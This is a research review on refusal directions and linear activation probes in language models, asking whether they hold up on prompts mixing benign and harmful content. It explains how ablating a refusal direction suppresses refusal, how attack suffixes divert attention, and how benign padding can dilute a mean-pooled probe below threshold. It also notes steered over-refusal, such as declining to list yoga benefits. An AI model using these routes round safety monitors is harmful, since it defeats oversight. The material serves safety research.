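# Mixed benign and harmful content and the geometry of refusal in language models

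## Refusal, activations and mixed prompts

A large language model is a program that continues text. After a model has learned from a large body of writing, its developers train it further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions and to refuse, or turn down, requests that break their safety policies. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual methods: fine-tuning on example instructions, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and direct training on pairs of better and worse answers.

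Harmful and harmless requests also produce different activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt. The difference is regular enough that a flat boundary can separate most of one kind from most of the other. Researchers use that boundary to explain refusal, and engineers use it to build detectors that need little computation. However, much of the evidence for it comes from prompts that are wholly harmful or wholly harmless. Many real inputs are mixed prompts, which contain both harmful and benign material, such as a forty-page document with one dangerous paragraph or a list of five requests of which one is objectionable. It is much less clear how well refusal or a detector will work on these.

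Safety training has also tended to skip mixed prompts. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI had traditionally trained the models in ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. They judged this a poor fit for dual-use requests, such as those in biology or cybersecurity, where a general answer is safe but a detailed one may not be. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, attribute part of the problem to the standard practice of combining one set of training prompts about helpfulness with another about safety, so that hardly any prompt calls for both. On pure safety prompts, over 30% of the answers they sampled received the lowest helpfulness score. They therefore merge a second intent into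 such prompts and train the model on answers that score well on both helpfulness and safety.

### From tokens to activations

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has a fixed vector of numbers, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector to which every layer adds its output. Large models have dozens of layers; Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80.

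Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

x′ = x + a  
x″ = x′ + m

Here x is the token's residual stream as it enters the layer, a is the update from attention, and m is the update from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one token at a time. An activation, h, is the value of the residual stream vector for one token at one layer.

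Attention is the only part of the layer that carries information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds up information from them in proportion to the weights. Information flows only forwards, so the activation of a token in the second sentence cannot reflect anything in the tenth. The weights are unequal and depend on the content, so a late token's activation need not be an average of the text before it. In principle, attention could take almost all its information from one harmful sentence among twenty benign ones, but how far it does so has to be measured.

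A chat program wraps the user's text in a template, with markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) call the template tokens after the instruction "post-instruction tokens". These tokens are the same for every prompt, but their activations vary because the model can attend to the whole instruction when processing them. Since the model is also about to produce the first word of its answer, these activations are a natural place to look for a decision to refuse.

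Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that the tokens that open the assistant's turn are unusually informative. They inserted these tokens again partway through an answer and trained a linear classifier on the activations there. It distinguished harmful from benign conversations with over 99.5% accuracy, much better than a classifier that read the last generated token. In their plots, the two kinds of conversation still overlapped immediately after the prompt, before any answer, though some of this overlap may come from reducing a very large number of dimensions to two. Still, the results suggest that separation depends on which token one reads and which prompts one compares.

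### A linear boundary and how a probe learns one

A linear boundary turns an activation into a single number, the score:

s = w·h + b

The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by the matching weight in w and sums the results, and b shifts the total. A score above zero puts the prompt on the harmful side.

Suppose activations had only two entries, with w = (2, 1) and b = −4. A harmful prompt at h = (3, 1) scores 6 + 1 − 4 = 3, and a harmless one at h = (1, 0.5) scores 2 + 0.5 − 4 = −1.5. The boundary is the line 2h₁ + h₂ = 4. Moving parallel to that line, say from (3, 1) to (1, 5), leaves the score at 3. In a real model the boundary is a hyperplane in thousands of dimensions, and the score still depends only on the activation's component along w.

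A linear probe is a classifier of this form. To train one, researchers collect prompts labeled "harmful" or "harmless", run each through the model, and record the activation at a chosen layer and token. A sigmoid function converts s to a value between 0 and 1, which is used as the probability that the prompt is harmful. Training adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty for wrong answers, which is largest when the probe is confident, and leaves the language model unchanged. A quicker method, which requires no fitting, uses the difference in means, the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues used this method to find a direction that suppresses refusal when removed and induces it when added.

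A probe adds almost no computation because it reads activations the model already computes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B to spot conversations that could lead to significant harm. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models given the same task, using roughly a millionth of the compute.

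### Counting the errors

The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that a detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it misses. For example, a probe might give four harmful prompts scores of 3, 2, 1 and −0.5, and five harmless prompts scores of 0.5, −1, −2, −2.5 and −3.5. With the threshold at zero, the probe misses one of the four harmful prompts, a false negative rate of 25%, and flags one of the five harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 20%.

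A third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In the example, the harmful prompt scores higher in 19 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.95. Chance performance would be 0.5, and perfect separation would be 1.

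If all nine scores drop by 2.5, their order and the AUROC of 0.95 stay the same, but only one harmful prompt remains above zero, so the probe misses 75% of them. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of shift in real models. After the models were fine-tuned on a hundred harmful examples, a probe from the intact model still ranked prompts with an AUROC between 0.750 and 0.995 across 72 measurements, but at its old threshold it classified at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of them. If benign padding shifted scores in a similar way, a high AUROC would not reveal it.

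The threshold also matters because of the volume of messages. A service that handles a million benign messages a day and accepts a false positive rate of 1% will flag 10,000 of them. At that rate, the best probe tested by McKenzie and colleagues caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, although its mean AUROC on their development data was above 0.95. The best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using such probes as a first filter whose alarms trigger a closer check, not as a standalone monitor whose mistakes directly affect users.

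Lee and colleagues report that the intact Llama-3.1-8B model separates pure harmful prompts from pure benign ones with an AUROC of 0.958 to 0.973. A classifier that used only which words occurred reached 0.834 to 0.846, so vocabulary alone separates the prompts fairly well. Three base models without safety training did nearly as well as their safety-trained descendants on the same prompts, at 0.907 to 0.944 against 0.946 to 0.976, so most of the separation was present before safety training.

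### Refusing and monitoring

A boundary that a researcher can draw through the activations therefore need not be the mechanism by which the model refuses. Weng and colleagues compared 18 base models with their post-trained versions and found that harmfulness was already readable in the base models and did not become systematically more readable after post-training. Post-training mainly strengthened the updates that push the model towards the vocabulary of refusal. A model can be much better at recognising harmful prompts than at refusing them. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Not Act on What You Know?* that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct correctly identified 84% of a set of disguised harmful prompts when asked to judge them, but withstood only 8% when it had to answer them.

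Monitoring is separate from refusal. It relies on a detector, whose output the operator can use to block a request or send it for review. Some detectors are probes that read the model's activations. Others, such as OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard, read only text. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) classes these two as external safeguards, in contrast to the internal ones that training builds into the model. A model may carry out a request that a probe on its own activations would have flagged, and it may refuse one that a text filter lets through. "The boundary fails on mixed prompts" therefore covers at least two claims, one about the model's refusals and one about the detector's classifications, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

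### Four kinds of input

The simplest mixed prompt puts a harmful request beside benign ones. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. A user asks for a classified ad seeking a fun, active roommate in Brooklyn and adds a racial exclusion. In the approved answer, the model writes the ad but leaves out the exclusion. A single score for the whole prompt, however accurate, cannot produce that answer because it doesn't identify which clause to drop.

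In another kind of mixed prompt, the task is benign but the material the user supplies is harmful. Chu and colleagues define a harmless task as one whose intent seems to break no usage policy when taken without the supplied text, such as "Translate this document". They argue that a model should stop if the document turns out to be dangerous, as a professional translators' association requires of its members in its code of ethics. OpenAI's 2025 Spec instead allowed the assistant to translate, summarise or reformat restricted text that the user had provided, as long as it added nothing new, on the grounds that the user already has the content. Its example is a request to translate into German a tourist's question about whether weed is legal and where to get it. OpenAI has since reorganised the Spec, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on October 29,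 2026. The disagreement affects measurement because the same faithful translation can count as a safety failure under Chu and colleagues' rule and as correct behaviour under the 2025 Spec.

Composed harm has no harmful part at all. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, test agents that operate a computer by reading screens and clicking. In one task a colleague asks for a spa session for Mei Lin. One page states that the hot tub runs at 40 °C; another, that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Writing I for the instruction and o₁ to oₙ for the screens, their condition is:

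harm(I) = false, and harm(oᵢ) = false for every i, but harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true

Each task has a benign version with one fact changed (here, the tub is at 32 °C), so that an agent cannot score well by refusing everything.

The remaining kind is benign text full of alarming words. "What is the volume of a spherical bomb with radius 1 meter?" is a geometry question, and under the 2025 Spec the assistant should give the answer, 4π/3 or about 4.2 cubic metres. If the user adds that they are building the bomb and buying explosives, the assistant should refuse, even though the arithmetic is the same. Prompts like the geometry question expose detectors that respond to vocabulary, and they make the boundary between harmful and benign prompts look less clean. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that when an algorithm sorted the activations of seemingly toxic and truly toxic prompts into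 two clusters, it placed fewer than 76% correctly even at the best layer. The algorithm had no labels to learn from, so a trained probe might do better. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tracks entropy (a measure of uncertainty) through the layers instead of using a probe. It also finds that harmful and safe prompts become harder to tell apart when the safe ones touch on policy-sensitive themes.

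### What separation leaves open

Even if a probe separates wholly harmful from wholly harmless prompts almost perfectly, it may not work on prompts that are both. The experiments behind such results mostly leave out intermediate cases, sometimes on purpose. Arditi and colleagues computed their averages from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, drawn from separate collections. McKenzie and colleagues had a language model rate the stakes of each example from 1 to 10 and discarded those rated 4 to 7, which is a sensible way to get clean labels. The formula s = w·h + b still assigns a score to every possible activation h, including those of prompts unlike anything in the training set, and nothing in the training constrains the scores for those prompts.

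The score's accuracy on a mixed prompt depends on where the model places the prompt's activation. If attention at the last tokens picks out the one harmful sentence, the activation may land among those of harmful prompts, and a boundary fitted without mixed prompts will still classify it correctly. If the activation is more like an average of the whole prompt, the harm signal weakens as the benign share grows, and this dilution eventually moves the prompt across the threshold. In composed harm, no single sentence is harmful, so the model has to infer the harm from the combination before any detector can read it. An AUROC of 0.99 on pure prompts is compatible with all three cases.

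If a linear detector missed the harmful part of a mixed prompt, that would not show that linearity caused the failure. The activation may contain no usable information about the harm, in which case a curved boundary would miss it too. Or the information may be there, but the detector's weights point in the wrong direction, its threshold is too high, or it reads the wrong token. In those cases, a linear probe with better training data could catch the harm.

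## The refusal direction and the evidence for more than one

Arditi and colleagues proposed that refusal depends on a single direction in activation space. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a single direction that induced refusal when added and suppressed it when removed. Later researchers found other directions that do the same, along with some that mostly change the wording of a refusal.

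Most of these results are compatible, because more than one direction can be enough to control refusal. Evidence that a direction controls refusal also does not show whether the model uses it to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is the more important question for mixed prompts.

### How the direction is computed

Arditi and colleagues took harmful instructions from four collections written to test safety, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions for training assistants. Besides the 128 prompts of each kind that went into the averages, they set aside 32 of each to choose among candidate directions. For a given layer and token position, the candidate is the difference in means:

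r = μ − ν

Let μ be the harmful average and ν the harmless one. Suppose activations had two entries, with μ = (7, 6) and ν = (4, 2). Then r = μ − ν = (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing r by 5 gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction as r and length 1.

They repeated this for every layer and every post-instruction token, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens would yield 160 candidates. They then tested each candidate on the validation prompts and chose the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and induced it when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. They did not consider how well a candidate separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

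None of these prompts mixed harmful and harmless material. The AdvBench and Alpaca prompts differ in harmfulness, subject matter, the kind of help they ask for, and whether the model usually refuses them. The difference in means reflects all four differences. Arditi and colleagues call r a "refusal direction" because of what it does, and they note that it might represent "harm", "danger", or something with no simple name.

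### Adding and removing it

To find out whether r matters to the model's behaviour, one has to change the activations and see what happens. Arditi and colleagues did this in two ways. In the first, they added r to the activation x of every token at the layer where they had found it:

x′ = x + r

In the second, ablation, they removed the component along r̂ and left the rest of the activation alone:

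x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x)

In the two-entry example, adding r to the harmless average (4, 2) gives (7, 6), the harmful average. A prompt at (8, 4) has a component along r̂ of 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 8. Ablation subtracts 8 × (0.6, 0.8), leaving (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along r̂. Addition needs only one layer, but ablation was applied at every layer and every token so that no later layer could write the direction back.

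The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and ablating the direction sharply reduced their refusals. Adding the direction increased refusals on 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. With the direction added, for example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The ablation results indicate that the direction was broadly necessary for refusal in these models, and the addition results indicate that it was broadly sufficient.

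They also examined how the direction arises in one small model, Qwen 1.8B. Each layer's attention is divided into several heads, each with its own weights over the earlier tokens. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction at the last token normally attended to the instruction. When the researchers appended random text to a harmful instruction, the last token's activation still pointed strongly along the refusal direction. A suffix optimised as an attack drew the heads' attention away from the instruction and suppressed the activation along that direction. The random suffix is the study's closest example of a mixed prompt, but it was meaningless text after an intact instruction, which is very different from one harmful sentence inside a coherent benign document.

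### Zero is not the same as "no refusal"

Ablation sets the component along r̂ to zero, which makes sense only if zero means the model has no tendency to refuse. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* that there is no reason to assume this. In the example, the harmless average has a component of 4 along r̂ and the harmful average has 9. Ablation sets both to 0, which is well below the harmless average and may be outside the model's normal range of activations.

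Their alternative uses the harmless average as the reference point:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x) + r̂(r̂·ν) + αr

With α = 0, every prompt ends up with a component of 4, the typical harmless value, and with α = 1, every prompt ends up with a component of 9. Simple addition doesn't do this, because a prompt that starts with a higher component still has a higher one afterward. A function with a constant term like this is called affine. The probe score s = w·h + b is also affine, where b is the constant.

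Marshall and colleagues tested the method on ten models, including Llama 3 70B, and it generally made refusal depend less on the prompt and more on the chosen α. The clearest case was an RWKV model, which processes text recurrently instead of with standard attention. Plain ablation made it produce gibberish, while the affine version produced coherent text. Models still did not respond identically to harmful and harmless prompts at the same α. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the vectors may be flawed or that ablation may leave some of the information behind.

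This corrects the single-direction account more than it contradicts it. The intervention still moves activations along one line, but it measures their position from a better reference point.

### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, raised a more serious challenge. They started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step to reduce a penalty, rather than subtracting averages. The penalty was large if the model still refused harmful prompts when the vector was ablated, if it still answered harmless prompts when the vector was added, or if ablation changed its answers to harmless prompts. The last term limited side effects. Ablating a difference-in-means direction tends to lower scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ablating the new vectors instead made that drop 40%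 smaller on average.

They then searched for whole regions of vectors that control refusal. They define a refusal cone of N dimensions as the set of all vectors

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least zero and not all of them zero

in which b₁ to b_N are perpendicular unit vectors, and every vector in the set induces refusal when added and suppresses it when ablated. In two dimensions the cone is a quarter of a plane. It contains b₁, b₂ and mixtures such as 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂, but not −b₁, since adding −b₁ would push the model away from refusal.

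They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To test a cone, they drew 256 vectors from it and measured the effect of ablating each. As they added dimensions, ablating the weakest vectors had much less effect, and this decline began at fewer dimensions in smaller models. In Gemma-2-2B, performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions. It is therefore better to read five as roughly the number of dimensions the search could reach before quality fell, not as a count of separate refusal mechanisms.

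Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. Removing one from an activation leaves the component along the other unchanged at that point, but later layers compute their updates from the altered activation, and those updates can differ in any direction, including the other one. Wollschläger and colleagues demonstrated this with a refusal vector perpendicular to the difference in means. When they ablated the vector, activations in later layers pointed less along the difference in means. Ablating the difference in means likewise made later activations point less along the vector.

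They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions u and v are representationally independent if ablating v leaves the cosine similarity between u and the activations unchanged at every layer, and vice versa. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. After adding this condition to the search, they still found several directions that affected refusal, although each tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating four or more of them together suppressed refusal more than ablating the difference in means.

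Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. I find the evidence for several directions stronger than the evidence for several mechanisms.

The search trained every vector to reproduce the same target answers, which came from models under intervention with the difference-in-means direction. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that these shared targets may limit how distinct the resulting mechanisms can be. The search also finds directions that work under intervention, whether or not the model uses them on ordinary prompts. The researchers partly checked whether it does, and found that changes to the input text could weaken the activations' alignment with one of the independent directions.

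Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, studied how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably. They call a behaviour t-dimensional if control improves as directions are added up to t and hardly improves after that. They used three standard statistical methods to extract up to five directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training, though the three methods produced different directions that worked about equally well.

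When a harmless question came with an instruction to refuse every request, even five directions could not reliably control the refusals. Some of the gap between these and safety refusals may come from the method, since the directions for instructed refusal came from comparing refusing and compliant answers to the same question, while the directions for safety refusal came from comparing harmful and harmless prompts. Still, the success of a single direction on safety refusals clearly does not extend to every kind of refusal.

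### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of refusal. Some concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others cover requests that lack necessary information or exceed the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person. For each category, they computed a difference in means from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones.

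In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, or an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. Several pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety categories resembled one another more than they resembled the categories about missing information or ability.

Despite these angles, adding any of the directions had much the same effect. The test set had 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that the unmodified model handled exactly half of each correctly. With any of the 11 directions added, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the benign ones. Its overall accuracy stayed near 50%, as expected from a model that refuses almost everything. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which produced refusal rates of only 65% to 70% in Llama-3-8B and about 50% in Qwen-7B.

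These figures alone are weak evidence that the directions all act as one control, because when nearly every answer is a refusal, their effects can differ only slightly. The evidence is stronger because Joad and colleagues also tried weaker settings, where refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together for each direction, though more gradually for the categories unrelated to safety.

The directions differed more in the style of refusal they produced. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human, and the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) isolated this effect in Gemma-2-9B. They took questions the model already declined, such as requests for its system prompt, and added the difference in means between harmful and neutral prompts.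 The model still refused over 80% of the time, but words about harm and safety rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same length gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16. The test used only ten questions, but all ten showed a high rate of such words at the strongest setting.

Ablation separated the categories more than addition did. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals of safety-related prompts collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. On a pooled test set, removing the main safety direction turned only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals into other answers, depending on the model, which is less than the collapse on safety prompts would suggest. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories changed 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals. In Qwen, however, removing a single-category direction,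 computed from over-refusals, also changed 73.5%.

To look for a common source, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They found a small core of features active across the categories and a larger set tied to particular topics or styles. Different combinations of these core features would explain why the directions point different ways but have similar effects.

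### Refusing for lack of knowledge

The categories in that comparison differ in topic and wording as well as in the reason for refusing, and either difference could change the directions. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for this with 213 matched groups of four prompts. One prompt in each group asks about something fictional or unsupported, so the model should say that it doesn't know. Another has the same form but asks for something sensitive, such as a real person's private details. The other two are controls, one for each of these prompts, with as few changes as possible to make the request answerable. They kept only groups in which all six models studied refused and answered as intended.

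Son and colleagues computed one direction for each type of refusal by subtracting the controls. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79, higher than is typical for Joad and colleagues' categories. Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each unit direction lies along a shared component halfway between the two. This figure follows from the cosine. For any two unit vectors with cosine c, the length along the halfway line is √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.71 even when the vectors are perpendicular.

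A probe trained on safety refusals and their controls classified the knowledge prompts with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86. A probe trained on the knowledge prompts classified the safety prompts with an accuracy of only 0.58 to 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. Differences between the two types of refusal became pronounced only in the final layers, where one direction was associated with words about uncertainty and the other with words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues propose that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. The late appearance of these differences fits their account, but the asymmetry between the probes appears from the early layers onwards, so the two types of refusal are not interchangeable even before the reason becomes explicit.

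### Reasoning models

Arditi and colleagues tested models that start answering right after the prompt. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which is written reasoning that can run to many sentences, and refusal may be determined at any point in it. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain, then scored each answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance.

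Fixing the chain of thought reduced the spread of the scores, so the prompt alone did not determine them. The average standard deviation fell from 0.212 to 0.108 in a version of Llama-8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and from 0.045 to 0.003 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. On some prompts, the Llama model's decision depended largely on the opening sentence of its reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B tended to reach its decision more gradually.

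Ablation still reduced refusals, but less consistently and with more damage to other abilities. On 487 held-out prompts, it cut GPT-OSS-20B's refusal rate from 93.4% to between 3.5% and 7.0%. But on 24 prompts that all four models had refused, the average compliance score after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and the source of the direction. Ablation also typically lowered scores on benign reasoning tests by a relative 5% to 30%, whereas Arditi and colleagues had found little damage to most general abilities in ordinary chat models. Directions taken from the end of the prompt and from the chain of thought generally had low cosine similarity.

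The comparison with ordinary chat models isn't exact. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed their directions by contrasting prompts that a model consistently refused with prompts it consistently answered, all from collections of harmful or borderline requests. This isolates refusal better than comparing AdvBench with Alpaca, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, a reading taken at the end of the prompt can come before a reasoning model's decision to refuse.

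### How one control can have many directions

A simplified model shows how most of these findings can be true at once. Suppose the later layers compute a refusal score w·h, where w has length 1, and the language model refuses when the score passes a threshold. Moving h a distance t along a unit vector v raises the score by t × cos θ, where θ is the angle between v and w. A direction with a cosine of 0.5 therefore works as well as w if h moves twice as far. This would explain why Joad and colleagues could induce refusal with 11 quite different directions.

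Ablation requires v and w to be much more closely aligned. If an activation lies entirely along w, removing v leaves a fraction 1 − cos²θ of the score. This is 19% for a cosine of 0.9 but 75% for a cosine of 0.5, which may well be enough for the model to refuse anyway. This is consistent with the poor transfer of many single-category directions under ablation.

Perpendicular directions can also contribute to a single score. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are a prompt's components along two perpendicular directions, and the model refuses whenever h₁ + h₂ is above 4. A harmful prompt is at (3, 3) and a harmless one is at (0.5, 0.5). Setting either component of the harmful prompt to zero lowers its total from 6 to 3, so the model answers. Adding 4 to either component of the harmless prompt raises its total from 1 to 5, so the model refuses. Each direction passes both of Arditi and colleagues' tests, and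 removing one doesn't change the component along the other, yet the model makes a single linear decision. Finding several refusal directions, even independent ones, therefore doesn't show that refusal is nonlinear or that the model makes several separate decisions.

Real models are more complicated than this. The interference that Wollschläger and colleagues measured between perpendicular directions arises in later layers, and other researchers have proposed nonlinear accounts of refusal. But the original finding requires only that one direction be enough to control refusal. Later findings show that this direction isn't unique, that its zero point must be chosen carefully, and that it covers some kinds of refusal and some kinds of model better than others.

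### Controlling refusal is not classifying prompts

In the last example, the model's boundary is the line h₁ + h₂ = 4, and neither of the two controlling directions is perpendicular to it. A mixed prompt at (3.2, 0.3) has a larger first entry than the fully harmful prompt at (3, 3), but its entries add up to only 3.5, so the model answers it. A detector that read only the first entry would rate the mixed prompt as more harmful and flag it, even though changing that entry is an effective way to control refusal.

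The difference in means can also be a poor boundary for purely statistical reasons, because it ignores how much the activations vary within each class. If both classes have the same bell-shaped spread and the entries vary independently, the best weights are the differences in means divided by the variances. With r = (3, 4) and variances of 1 and 16, the weights are proportional to (3, 0.25), so the second entry gets little weight because it varies so much. The cosine between these weights and r is only 0.66.

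Khindkar and Povarova measured a similar gap in Gemma-2-9B, where the direction perpendicular to their fitted boundary had a cosine of 0.68 with the difference in means. The match with the example is a coincidence. The measurement is also fragile because they fitted the boundary to ten prompts per class in a 3,584-dimensional space, where, as they point out, countless boundaries separate the training prompts perfectly.

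Evidence from other languages is more substantial. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages. The refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages, and ablating the English one greatly reduced refusal in the others. But harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct clusters outside English. In Llama-3.1-8B, the silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated clusters are (the maximum is 1), was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. So a direction can still control refusal in languages where harmful and harmless prompts are much less clearly separated.

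Wang and his co-authors argue that this weaker separation makes models easier to jailbreak in other languages. Their figures fit that explanation only loosely. Llama complied with 3.5% of the harmful prompts in German, close to the 1.9% in English, despite a much lower silhouette score. It complied with 82.9% in Yoruba, even though the silhouette score of 0.32 was higher than in German. Clustering at the layer that gives the best refusal direction evidently predicts poorly what the model will refuse. Other researchers have found a separate harmfulness direction, which may represent the judgement that comes before refusal.

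Son and colleagues matched harmful and harmless prompts by topic and form, and built their final set so that all six models refused every harmful prompt and answered every harmless control. A linear probe trained to separate the two kinds of prompt, at the layer where the safety and knowledge directions agreed most, was right only 82% to 86% of the time. The models' behaviour therefore separated these prompts better than the probe did. A different layer or more training data might have improved the probe, since they chose the layer for the agreement between directions and had only 213 matched groups.

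## What a linear boundary implies for a mixture

If a mixed prompt's activation is an average of the activations of its parts, enough benign text will move it across any linear boundary fitted to wholly harmful and wholly harmless prompts, and the boundary will misclassify it as harmless. The algebra is sound, but a transformer averages its input only in a limited sense.

The derivations that follow are original reasoning from the score formula, s = w·h + b, and not published results.

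### The averaging model

Take a prompt in which a share p of the tokens is harmful and the rest are benign. In the averaging model, its activation is

h = p·h_harmful + (1 − p)·h_benign

where h_harmful and h_benign are the activations that the two parts would produce alone. Substituting this into the score formula gives

s = p·s_harmful + (1 − p)·s_benign

The constant b drops out of sight because p and 1 − p add up to 1.

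Suppose the harmful part alone scores +6 and the benign part −2. The mixture then scores 8p − 2, which is above zero only while p exceeds 0.25. With 100 harmful tokens, the score falls like this:

| Benign tokens added | Harmful share p | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +6 |
| 100 | 0.5 | +2 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 900 | 0.1 | −1.2 |

The score falls to the threshold at 300 benign tokens, and the probe stops flagging the prompt. If the harmful text scored +12, the score would reach the threshold at 600 benign tokens. With the original harmful score, lowering the threshold to −1 would raise the limit from 300 to 700, but the probe would then flag every benign prompt that scores above −1. As the benign share grows, the score approaches −2, so a threshold low enough to catch every mixture would also catch typical benign text.

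In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a common detector, the mean-pooled linear probe, which scores every token with the same weights and averages the scores. They note that taking the maximum instead prevents benign tokens from diluting the signal from harmful ones.

The figures of +6 and −2 are a simplification even for a mean-pooled probe, because a token's activation depends on the text before it. Lindsey and colleagues (2025, Transformer Circuits Thread) traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and often found the same feature active on many neighbouring tokens. Benign tokens just after a harmful sentence may therefore score well above −2, which would slow the dilution. A benign introduction could also lower the score of the harmful text that follows it.

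The condition p > 0.25 concerns a proportion, and averages can express conditions of this kind. In *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation*, Schönherr and Lutz (2025) studied graph neural networks, in which each node combines information from its neighbours. They proved that networks that take the mean of this information can express conditions of the form "at least a certain ratio of the neighbours has this property". If a different network may be used for each size of graph, the mean is more expressive than the maximum and less expressive than the sum. If a single network must handle every size, the mean is less expressive than both, under fairly natural assumptions. Similarly, a ratio chosen for a probe on short prompts may be useless on long ones.

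### Composed harm under averaging

Averaging has a more serious consequence for composed harm, where no part is harmful alone. Let the parts have activations h₁ to hₙ, and let the weights λ₁ to λₙ be at least zero and add up to 1. Then

s(λ₁h₁ + … + λₙhₙ) = λ₁s(h₁) + … + λₙs(hₙ)

Under averaging, a mixture's score cannot exceed the highest score among its parts. If a linear detector scores every part at or below zero, and so passes them all, it also passes the mixture. No choice of weights or threshold, and no amount of training data, lets a linear detector catch composed harm while passing every part. In Zhou and colleagues' spa task, a detector that correctly passed both the page about the hot tub and the page about Mei Lin's pregnancy would also have to pass their average.

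The activations that a linear rule passes form a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The activations that pass several linear rules at once also form a convex region. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a safe region in the form of a polytope, the set of points on the safe side of several boundaries at once. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) writes the condition as φₖ·z ≤ ξₖ for every boundary k. If a mixture's vector z is the average of its parts' vectors, the extra boundaries cannot detect harm composed of parts that each pass.

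The extra boundaries can create a new kind of error. If the safe region is everything between −1 and 1 on a line, harmful parts at −2 and 2 average to 0, which is inside it. This cannot happen with a single linear boundary, because its harmful side is also convex.

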